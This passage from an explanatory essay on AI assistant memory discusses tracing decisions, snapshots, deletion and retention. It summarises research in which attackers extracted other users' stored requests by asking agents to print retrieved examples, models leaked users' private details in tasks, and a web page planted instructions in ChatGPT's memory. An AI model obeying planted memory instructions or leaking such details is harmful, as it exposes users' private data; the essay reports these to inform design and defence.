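An investigator could then use the same model to run the request 20 times with the memory and 20 times without it. Repeated runs are needed because the answers can vary. If the assistant picked California 18 times with the memory and once without it, the memory very probably caused the mistake. The test would not determine whether the assistant should have asked Ana which city she meant.

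The snapshot also keeps a fact Ana wanted to delete, and her sister never agreed to any of this. The company can limit the harm by storing only the memories the assistant retrieved for the purchase. If it saved all of the assistant's memories, a dispute about a plane ticket could reveal that Ana has diabetes.

A hash of the memory from 4 May would reveal much less. As with Clara's loan record, it could prove what the memory contained only if Ana had kept both a copy and the random number added before hashing. Without her copy, the company could at most show that the memory had changed since the purchase. That would still be useful, because the company would then know not to trust its repeat of the request.

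Without a snapshot or a hash, the company would have only the order for a ticket to California and Ana's statement that she hadn't wanted it.

Some ChatGPT plans offer a version history for saved memories, which could serve as a snapshot if the old versions survive deletion. Otherwise Ana would do better to save a copy of the memory before deleting it. In American courts, people who expect a lawsuit generally have to preserve relevant evidence too, so deleting the memory could weaken her case. An assistant could help by letting users switch off a memory without erasing it while a dispute is open.

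### Experiments on leaks from memory

Keeping more memory makes decisions easier to reconstruct, but it also gives attackers more to steal. In *Unveiling Privacy Risks in LLM Agent Memory* (2025), Bo Wang, Weiyi He and colleagues attacked two agents, one that answered questions about medical records and one that shopped online. Each agent stored 200 requests from earlier users and retrieved similar ones as examples for new tasks.

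The researchers acted as ordinary users and asked the agents to include the retrieved examples in their output. With 30 prompts, they extracted 50 different requests from the medical agent and 26 from the shopping agent. Each agent kept a single memory for all its users. Giving each user a separate memory, as ChatGPT does, prevents this particular attack.

An agent with a separate memory can still reveal private details when it writes to other people for its user. *CIMemories* (2025), by Niloofar Mireshghallah and colleagues, tested this with invented users, each with more than 100 personal details. Models had to complete tasks for which some details were necessary and others inappropriate. For example, a medical diagnosis may belong in a letter to an insurer but not in one to a landlord.

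The worst models revealed up to 69% of the details in situations where they should have kept them private. GPT-5 did much better, but its share rose from 0.1% after one task to 9.6% after 40, and reached 25.1% when the researchers ran the same prompts five times. Newer models may be more careful. GPT-5 also revealed different details in response to identical prompts, which matters for tracing. An investigator who repeated a request and saw no leak could not conclude that the original answer had leaked nothing.

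Attackers can also add entries to memory. In November 2025 the security company Tenable described weaknesses in ChatGPT that let a web page plant instructions in a user's memory. Those instructions could make ChatGPT leak private data in later conversations. A snapshot should therefore record where each memory came from, as the example above does. Otherwise an investigator might assume that Ana had supplied a preference that came from a malicious page.

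### Whether deletion removes a memory's influence

Deleting a memory removes the entry, but the agent may already have acted on it and saved the result as a new memory. After buying the ticket, Ana's assistant might save "flies to California in May". If she deletes only the memory about her sister, the assistant could still use the newer one to favour California in the next booking.

Zidi Xiong, Yuping Lin and colleagues studied a similar process in *How Memory Management Impacts LLM Agents* (2025). They gave agents a series of tasks and let them store their solutions for later use. When a new task closely resembled a stored one, the agents tended to produce a similar solution, even if the old one was wrong. They could then store the new mistake as another example. The researchers tried stricter rules for adding records, and rules for deleting records that were old or had led to poor results.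 Using both kinds of rules improved performance by an average of 10 percentage points over storing everything.

This is good evidence that deletion can change what an agent does, but the researchers measured task success, not whether every effect of a deleted record had disappeared. They could test that by comparing an agent that had deleted a memory with an otherwise identical agent that had never had it. If the two behaved differently on the same requests, some influence of the memory would remain. Companies that promise deletion should run this test, particularly if their assistants continually rewrite a summary of their stored memories, as ChatGPT's newer memory does.

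OpenAI may also use chats and memories from personal accounts to train its models unless the user turns this off. Deleting a chat does not by itself undo training that has already used it.

### Choosing what to keep and for how long

An assistant could forget each task when it finished, while the company kept detailed logs for a year or more. This would suit investigators, because little from earlier tasks could influence a decision, and the logs would show most of what did influence it. But the company would have a large archive that thieves could steal and, as OpenAI's dispute shows, courts could demand. Users would also lose the convenience of an assistant that knew their preferences.

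If the assistant remembered Ana's preferences for years but the company deleted its records of individual actions after a month, the assistant would be more convenient for her and a court could collect less. But this combination of long memory and short logs is the worst for tracing. Old information could influence a purchase, and if Ana complained after the records were deleted, nobody could tell which information had influenced it. ChatGPT's rules avoid part of this problem because ordinary chats stay in the history until the user deletes them.

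Users could also hold the records themselves. The company would sign each purchase record, including the memory used, send it to Ana and keep only a hash. She could produce the record in a dispute, and the signature would show that she hadn't changed it. But she might lose it, or withhold it if it showed that the mistake was hers. A court could order her to hand it over, which would expose far fewer people than an order for 20 million chats.

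How long a company should keep records depends on what the agent did. Card networks often give customers about 120 days to dispute a charge, so 30 days is too short for purchase records. A company could keep the purchase record, and the few memories the agent used to make the purchase, for 120 days. It could also give the user a signed copy and delete ordinary conversation logs after 30 days. In Ana's case, the company would still have had the note about her sister on 10 June and could have deleted it in September.
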